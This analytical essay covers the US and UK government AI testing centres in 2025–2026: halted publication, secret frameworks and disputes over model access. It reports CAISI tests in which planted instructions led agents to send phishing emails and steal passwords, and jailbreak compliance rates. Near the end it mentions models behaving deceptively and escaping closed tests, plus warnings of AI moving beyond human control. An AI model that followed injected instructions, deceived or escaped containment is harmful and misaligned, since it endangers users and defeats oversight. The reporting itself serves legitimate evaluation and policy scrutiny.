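Humane Intelligence had already published findings from a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, in which 2,244 people attacked eight language models. It did so after government and corporate partners had reviewed them, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The Pentagon also announced the results of an exercise that the nonprofit ran on chatbots for military medicine. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports more than 200 participants and over 800 findings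 of possible vulnerabilities and biases. These totals don't let outsiders check much, but the government did at least make them public.

The companies whose products were tested in Arlington had staff there, so they presumably learned what had gone wrong. Firms that build on Llama, which Meta lets others download and adapt, were worse off. A firm offering a Llama chatbot to Gujarati speakers had good reason to want to know that the model's safeguards might fail in that language, but it would have had to wait until August 2025 to read about the problem in the press.

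The report would also have helped users of NIST's risk profile. The researchers had found parts of the profile unworkable within months of its release, when companies were deciding whether to adopt it. NIST could use the findings without publishing them, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so in the revision now under way.

No official version of the report appears to have come out by October 2026. Kennedy and colleagues describe the exercise's aims and design but give no figures for its results. They wrote that their presentation at the 2025 CAMLIS conference would discuss the findings, so the audience there may have heard more. NIST's *AI Evaluations*, an overview from May 2024, promised researchers output from all three levels of testing in the ARIA pilot, including red teaming. That would cover the online contest but probably not Arlington, which Kennedy and colleagues treat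 as a separate exercise.

The attacks have lost most of their value because they worked on systems from 2024 that developers have since updated or replaced. The assessment of the risk categories remains more useful, and it contains no instructions an attacker could use.

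## The US AI testing centre in 2026: dismissals, a halt to reports and a secret framework

In 2026 the White House took much closer control of CAISI, the federal centre that tests American AI models before release. It pushed out a director after four days, and unnamed officials told reporters that it had ordered the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Much of this account rests on anonymous sources, as does the account of the unpublished Arlington report. But CAISI's own dated documents show that at least two assessments, both of Chinese models, came out after the halt began.

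### A small centre without a legal basis

CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so its director reports through the head of NIST to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. CAISI's independence has no basis in law, although the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, described it as an independent division of the department. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the centre has no permanent legal standing and that bills to provide it have not passed. Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, so the same small office has to both help companies and test them.

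The centre's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's press release on those deals, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure their full capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

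The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. This probably explains why the Associated Press reports that Britain's AISI receives eight times as much money as CAISI, while Transformer reports almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

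### A director's four days and a deleted notice

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, took over CAISI in April 2026 and was dismissed four days later. He had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. The explanation for his dismissal comes from unnamed officials. The Washington Post reported that people in the White House were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open conflict. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that they thought this conflict led to his dismissal.

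A government has good reason to worry about a tester who used to work for a company whose models he will test, but it would normally settle the matter before appointing him, and Burns had already given up his shares. He had also worked for OpenAI, and there is no report that this troubled anyone. If the officials described the motive accurately, the White House was less concerned about conflicts of interest in general than about one company it disliked.

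Chris Fall replaced him and announced the May agreements. Later that month the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website. In June the Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it until the president's executive order on AI testing was complete. This is plausible, because reports had appeared the day before the announcement that the administration was considering compulsory reviews of new models, and a press release celebrating voluntary ones would have seemed inconsistent with that.

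The deletion suppressed little, since press-release sites still carry the text and it contained no test results. It matters mainly because, if the Journal's sources are right, the White House ordered it and was already deciding what a unit three levels down in the Commerce Department could keep on its website.

### The June order and the halt to reports

Trump signed the order on 2 June after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the order, he asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and told officials to write a framework for testing them. Participation is voluntary. The Journal described the order as a win for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury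 secretary, who both wanted more emphasis on security in model testing. The White House published a national-security memo at about the same time, and its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

The following week the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre could still test models and brief other agencies. The same people said that some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and that some were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

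The administration has not published any such instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she neither confirmed nor explained the halt. The Associated Press later reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the halt itself is fairly well established. The claims about who ordered it and why depend on the Journal's unnamed sources.

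Their account reads more like a dispute over authority, including control of publication, than an attempt by politicians to bury an embarrassing result. None of them mentioned a particular finding that anybody wanted to hide. Such a dispute can still stop an oversight body from publishing, and a halt that covers future reports will block embarrassing findings along with harmless ones, whatever the intent.

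### Export controls on Anthropic's models

CAISI also had little private influence, as became clear the same month when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the administration forced the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States.

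CAISI's parent department made this decision about the dangers of particular AI models, so the centre's tests should have been central to it, but Transformer's account suggests they were not. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome came from a contest among people with influence over the president: Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

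Transformer concluded that the administration had "sidelined" the centre. This is different from capture, because a government can overrule or ignore its testers' findings, even foolishly, without corrupting them. After the halt to reports, outsiders could not tell which had happened. With no published assessment, critics and defenders of the export controls had to guess what CAISI had found about Mythos 5. The controls would look prudent if it had found the model more dangerous than its rivals, but like part of the feud with Anthropic if it had found the model no more dangerous.

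Transformer also compared the safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published alongside these models. The documents list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but the companies choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have passed on its results in confidence.

Fall resigned in July after a few months in the job. No public evidence connects his departure to the export controls or the halt. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, so CAISI has no leader of its own to argue for publication.

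### A framework that the public may not read

On 3 August the White House announced that the testing framework was ready. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also had not said who had seen the framework.

CBS News found in September that the document was still confidential, so outsiders could not tell what requirements a model had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

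There are arguments for keeping such a framework's test questions and technical methods secret. A developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to answer them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government does not know how to detect. But these arguments don't justify hiding from the public which risks the tests cover, who decides whether a model passes, or what happens if it fails, some of which the companies presumably know already.

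The export controls also make it harder to believe that the reviews are voluntary. A developer considering refusing one knows that the Commerce Department has recently cut off foreign access to a competitor's best models. In a letter of 3 August, reported by MeriTalk, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach to restricting models "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that it would push customers towards Chinese models, which American officials cannot cut off. They asked for a reply within 30 days.

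Ten days later Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI itself. His footnotes cite the Post's report on Burns's dismissal and an assessment of a Chinese model that the centre published in July. By then, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. It would be odd to explain the halt as a favour to OpenAI, because the company had asked for a stronger centre, though it may have had its own reasons for asking, such as preferring testers it already knows to security agencies it doesn't.

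### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework and then a lawsuit. By mid-September, the White House's science and technology office had produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed that they contained page after page of grey blocks. The readable parts disclosed little more than that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

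Heavy redaction is weak evidence of bad faith, since American law lets agencies withhold classified material and internal deliberations. Withholding a finished framework is harder to justify, because companies are already submitting models under it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also asked the White House to release it. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

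Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to agree a timetable for the remaining documents soon. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in a later letter, which the nonprofit shared with The Information, the administration declined to hand over key documents. The letter came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which refused to release the rules for testing. Cairncross, who runs the office, is the official whom the Journal's sources had named in connection with the halt to CAISI's reports.

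### Closer to the president

By the autumn the administration was reorganising its AI work around a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI took its third name to match the term, and NIST changed the title of its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Its sources were two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. An informal reporting line is hard to document because no statute, order or organisation chart has to change. It could mean a weekly phone call to share results, or a White House aide reading each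 assessment before the head of NIST does.

There is a reasonable case for giving CAISI a direct line to the officials who decide whether to restrict a model. In June CAISI had the technical evidence, but the president was listening to other people. A direct line might get test results to those officials, and might also bring the prominence and money that supporters of the arrangement hope for. Britain offers some support for this view. Transformer considers AISI more influential across government than CAISI, and AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

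But AISI publishes as well as advises. CAISI's staff seem to have a more powerful reader now but no public audience, so the White House can deal in private with results it dislikes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press he was concerned that the administration is presenting model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

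### Assessments of Chinese models

NIST still published some CAISI assessments after the reported halt. It released one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 17 July, about five weeks after the Journal's story. The same month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model that another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, had released on 16 July. Three earlier assessments also covered Chinese models, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

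| Chinese model assessed | Date | Before or after the June halt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Released 30 September 2025 | Before | Behind American models on performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | Before | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Released 1 May 2026 | Before | About eight months behind the American frontier |
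| GLM-5.2 | Dated 8 July, released 17 July 2026 | After | Similar overall to an American model from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | Released July 2026, jointly with AISI | After | Well behind the best American models on cyberattacks |

CAISI seems to have published no comparable report devoted to an American model in this period, although it was testing many of them. The imbalance began before the halt and was partly open policy, because the White House had told the centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models.

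The first assessment produced results that a politician could use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The gaps were largest on software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The testers also planted malicious instructions in material that the models read while working as agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow these instructions, and in simulation some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

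Lutnick used the press release to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results gave some support to his claims. But readers can easily mistake results for advertising when they are released with a minister's claim of victory. That is unfortunate, because the security findings would matter to anyone building a product on DeepSeek.

A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds. This is a first-hand account, which is better evidence than hearsay. It suggests that indecision can delay even findings that are convenient for the government.

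### How the centre measured the gap

The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more careful, and less flattering to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is then

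p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this method, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek's model most closely matched GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

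DeepSeek's own figures had put its model only about two months behind. The difference between that estimate and CAISI's comes largely from the choice of tests. On mathematics, the Chinese and American models scored within a few points of one another. On PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping tests private is justified because a model may have seen public questions in training, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning some of the tests behind the headline figure. CAISI reduced the room for manipulation by committing to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

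It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Its 2025 cost comparison had favoured the American side. An office that shaped its results to please Lutnick would have had a reason to leave out the new comparison.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published after the halt, contains more unwelcome news. The testers found the model roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyber tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It was probably the most capable model that anyone could download at the time. It resisted every publicly available hijacking attack the testers tried. But it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits.

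To compare safeguards, CAISI ran the downloadable version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers apply for the public. It acknowledged that Z.ai's online service might have given different results. The choice is defensible, since an attacker can also download the model, but it makes the American products look better than a comparison of the companies' public services might have.

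CAISI tested Kimi K3 with a British partner, which makes it harder to alter the results for political reasons. The testers gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so CAISI's claims about Chinese models can be compared with a second set of results. The same comparison isn't possible for American models, because there is no public American assessment of them.

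### National security or capture

The administration can make a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on their abilities might reveal to a foreign government what American agencies can detect. Several departments also have a stake in the subject and need coordination. If the instruction to CAISI was to pause briefly while a new system took shape, it was routine.

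The report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, weakens the security argument. For comparison, CAISI included scores for American models. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's most powerful model, had the highest score listed on a benchmark of software exploitation, 57% against 21% for GLM-5.2. The government therefore published a measure of a leading American model's cyberattack skills five weeks after the reported halt. A single score is much less sensitive than a description of how a model breaks into a system, but it shows that the centre could publish at least this much without revealing anything officials considered too dangerous.

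The government does badly on the four questions that separate legitimate control from capture. It has given no public reason for the halt beyond a general remark about cooperation between agencies. The Journal's sources said the halt would last until the June order was implemented, but the framework was ready by 3 August and the Associated Press found the centre still not publishing in November.

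The evidence is strongest for unequal treatment, because it rests on publication dates rather than anonymous officials. Assessments of Chinese models came out during a period when none devoted to American models did. The White House may have made an exception for Chinese models because the Action Plan required those reports, or the halt may have been looser than the Journal's sources believed. Under either explanation the result is uneven, because the public learns about a Chinese model's weaknesses from a US government test but about those of American models mostly from their makers and British testers.

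This is bias in what CAISI publishes, with little sign of bias in its measurements. The shrinking gap, the lower cost of DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking all count against the message Lutnick drew from the first report. The staff appear to have kept measuring honestly while others decided which results the public would see. On that evidence, the capture is partial, affecting appointments and publication but not shown to affect the tests.

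An outside check would help to settle the matter, but the government has resisted attempts at one. It sent Protect Democracy redacted pages and then a refusal. The five senators had suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which would have protected real secrets. The framework was still unpublished in September, after their deadline had passed.

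## Britain's AI Security Institute: a narrower remit and access that depended on Washington

Because CAISI publishes so little about American models, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has become the main government source of public findings about them. Its position is weak for that role because British ministers decide what it studies and American companies decide whether it sees their models. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those companies to delay AISI's access.

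### A research team with no law behind it

AISI has no founding statute and has always been part of a ministry. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the science ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him and his cabinet. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the official fact sheet, the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI. The Cabinet Office therefore both promotes AI and employs the people who look for its faults, much as the science ministry did before.

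In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer about compulsory testing in July 2025, Clark (2025) promised that the government would bring forward a law on AI. That October, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) answered a similar question, also under the title *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 models. In November 2026, AISI still had no power to compel anyone.

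Voluntary access can be extensive. In a post about its work with CAISI, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A legal order might secure less, because a hostile company could hand over a model without explaining how its defences work. But voluntary cooperation varies by company and by model. In 2025 British lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the transparency it had promised at a summit in Seoul. The company later gave the institute early access to Gemini 3.

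AISI does not appear to have published any rule on who has the final say over its reports. In 2024 it promised to publish "a select portion" of its results but did not say who would select them. It posts research on its own website, and ministers take part in the larger releases. In December 2025, the science ministry launched AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined two years of test results. In the ministry's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan presented the findings as proof of how seriously Britain takes responsible AI. Jade Leung, identified by both her AISI and Downing Street titles, also praised them. None of this shows that a minister has blocked a report, but there appears to be no written rule to prevent it.

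The government also limits what the public knows about AISI's tests. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under this policy, outsiders could not tell whether AISI's testers had missed the problem, found it and kept quiet, or never had early access to Grok.

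### The 2025 renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the press release announcing the change.

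The institute's remit was wider before it was renamed. According to McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute in 2023, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The earlier remit also covered AI's wider effects on society, the danger of systems becoming autonomous, and the effectiveness of safety measures.

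Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's defence is more convincing, because the examples in the institute's 2024 account of its methods, such as microbiology and insider trading, had little to do with bias. Kyle's claim is harder to accept, since a ministry doesn't normally announce that a body will stop focusing on something it had never planned to study. The institute itself later wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

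Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. That work is useful, but it does not replace testing the most advanced models before release, which AISI was much better placed to do.

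The letter also shows that the minister controls AISI's scope. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let others download them. This instruction widened the institute's work, but he had just removed a subject from it in the same way.

The institute's published output changed less than its name, though work on bias is the clearest loss. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers subjects that the institute considers critical to national security and public safety, which would also have fit its old remit. Some social research survived too. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when users ask.

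### How much Washington had to do with it

Kyle announced the change less than four weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and three days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. The ministry's wording may also reflect American influence. Sunak had spoken of bias and *misinformation*, while Kyle's ministry spoke of bias and *freedom of speech*. Supporters of government work on misinformation and critics who see it as a threat to free speech are often talking about the same work, and the new American administration was firmly among the critics.

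Still, Britain acted before the United States. The American institute kept "safety" in its name until June 2025, and the White House's instruction to remove misinformation from federal AI guidance came in July. British ministers could have anticipated these decisions but could not have copied them. They also had their own reasons to act. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had told his ministers in January to make AI adoption and growth a top priority, and a body devoted to national security fits that policy more easily than one that might call a popular product discriminatory. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the two announcements together but described them as separate.

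Kyle's letter is further evidence that he was not simply trying to please Washington. He told Onwurah that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. A minister narrowing the institute's remit to suit Trump's officials would have had little reason to keep that subject. No record of an American request has emerged, and American politics probably affected the timing and wording of the announcement more than it affected the research that followed.

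By most standards this was legitimate control. An elected government announced a priority, gave its reasons and told parliament where the dropped work had gone. It narrowed AISI's scope but did not interfere with any existing finding.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

The dispute of 2026 was about access. AISI had already seen Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by the time of the June export controls on them. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of parliament, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the models before their release. Later that month, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described a similar intervention, a request that OpenAI limit a model's release. Sam Altman wrote to his staff that the company had told the government such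 limits were "not our preferred long term model".

In July, Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to important technology at the whim of its allies. By August the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to anonymous sources in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House maintained that the companies took part voluntarily.

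Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group on 1 September. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model first, although comparable American organisations had received access. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

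AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to a Commons committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, yet AISI had been able to test it. De Zoete's explanation was accurate, but it did not address why the exception for Mythos 5 no longer applied to the next version.

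On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with parliament. AISI changed departments that July, which may explain the delay. But AISI has no statute of its own, so parliamentary questioning is one of the few outside checks on it.

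A more general explanation for the missing model appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials said to have halted CAISI's reports.

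The American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only about three weeks earlier. Both can be true if American agencies finished with Astra first. In that case the White House was delaying partners' access, which would matter less than a ban, provided that partners received the models before they went on sale.

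Although the White House only asked, neither company could easily refuse so soon after the June export controls.

### Seventeen days, or longer

Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Burnham was at the United Nations to promote AISI as a leader in global AI safety, while Trump was dismissing worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials publicly played down the White House's request while negotiating privately. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said talks with the American government and the developers had run from a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly.

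On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Press Association story carried by LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, called this a reversal of a White House ban. Narayan was more cautious, saying that Britain had worked to "retain" access, which implied that it had never lost it. A Reuters story in The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

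The gaps in the official account make it hard to establish which models AISI missed.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | What is public about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | Had access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No access before release; no confirmed access since |
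| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Possibly covered by the White House's request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Possibly covered by the White House's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Autumn, to a restricted group | Under test by 12 October |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has admitted it did not receive. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House's request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this. Losing early access to a model on general sale does limited damage, because testers can still buy the public version. They lose the weeks before release, when a developer can most easily fix a fault, and any version with reduced safeguards. If they are denied a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, they have no version to test.

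Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is probably too short. That is the time between 25 September, when the British official confirmed the request, and Narayan's announcement, so their figure seems to cover only the period when the dispute was public. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 41 days, from the model's release to the announcement, and Narayan did not say that the wait was over. If the White House's request covered the three later models and "the latest generation" included them, the gap after each release was at most 20 days.

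The terms of the settlement are also unknown. Britain may have offered nothing and simply kept asking, but it could also have agreed to conditions that affect the independence of the tests, such as showing results to American agencies before publishing them. There is no evidence of such a condition, and neither government has published anything that rules one out.

### Security, protectionism and free speech

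The White House had a respectable reason for going first, since a country might want to repair its own systems before any foreign agency, even a friendly one, receives a model that can find weaknesses in them. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website.

However, the request was a poor example of legitimate control. It had no published text and no time limit. The only explanation came from an anonymous official, and nobody outside the two governments and the companies could check whether the American reviews had to come first.

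Some British officials saw the restrictions as protectionism. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, expected more to follow, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network of testing institutes that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, AISI's technical quality would not protect it, because better foreign tests would give Washington more reason to worry about who runs them.

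Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, offered a different explanation, suggesting that Britain might receive American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. AISI has no part in that regulation, and its ministry publicly removed freedom of speech from the institute's concerns in 2025. If the government hoped this would keep AISI out of disputes with the United States, it did not work for long. When a tester's access depends on goodwill, it can suffer because of policies that other parts of the tester's government have adopted.

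Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be mandatory because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A British law would help against a reluctant company but less against the White House, since an American developer given conflicting orders by the two governments would probably obey its own and delay its British release.

### AISI's reports on American models

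AISI has still published bad news about American models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that AISI expected further gains with more computing power, but that it stressed it had run the tests under controlled conditions and given the model explicit instructions.

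The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, publicised this finding in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which told companies that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than other models. The result suited almost everyone involved. It supported the government's campaign for better cyber defences, and Anthropic had little reason to object to a report that its product was powerful.

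AISI's August report criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for deceptive behaviour, and within weeks Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The White House's request is a better explanation for this than retaliation, for which the evidence is poor. OpenAI faced the same criticism and still gave AISI early access to Astra. Anthropic was also open about problems with its models, publishing its own review on 9 September of four incidents in which they had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

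AISI went further in November, when its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham dated Sunday the 29th. Downing Street published it the next afternoon, after Burnham had quoted from it to a parliamentary committee. The institute also posted it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The speed suggests that the directors may have written it to be published.

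The directors warned that AI companies were increasingly using their own systems to build the next ones. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better ones without human involvement. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying Politico's account, reports that the directors thought this prospect had come much closer in recent months, and that clear signs of it might appear only after it had begun. The Straits Times quotes their judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors were "highly uncertain" about their main conclusion, that AI could advance beyond human control.

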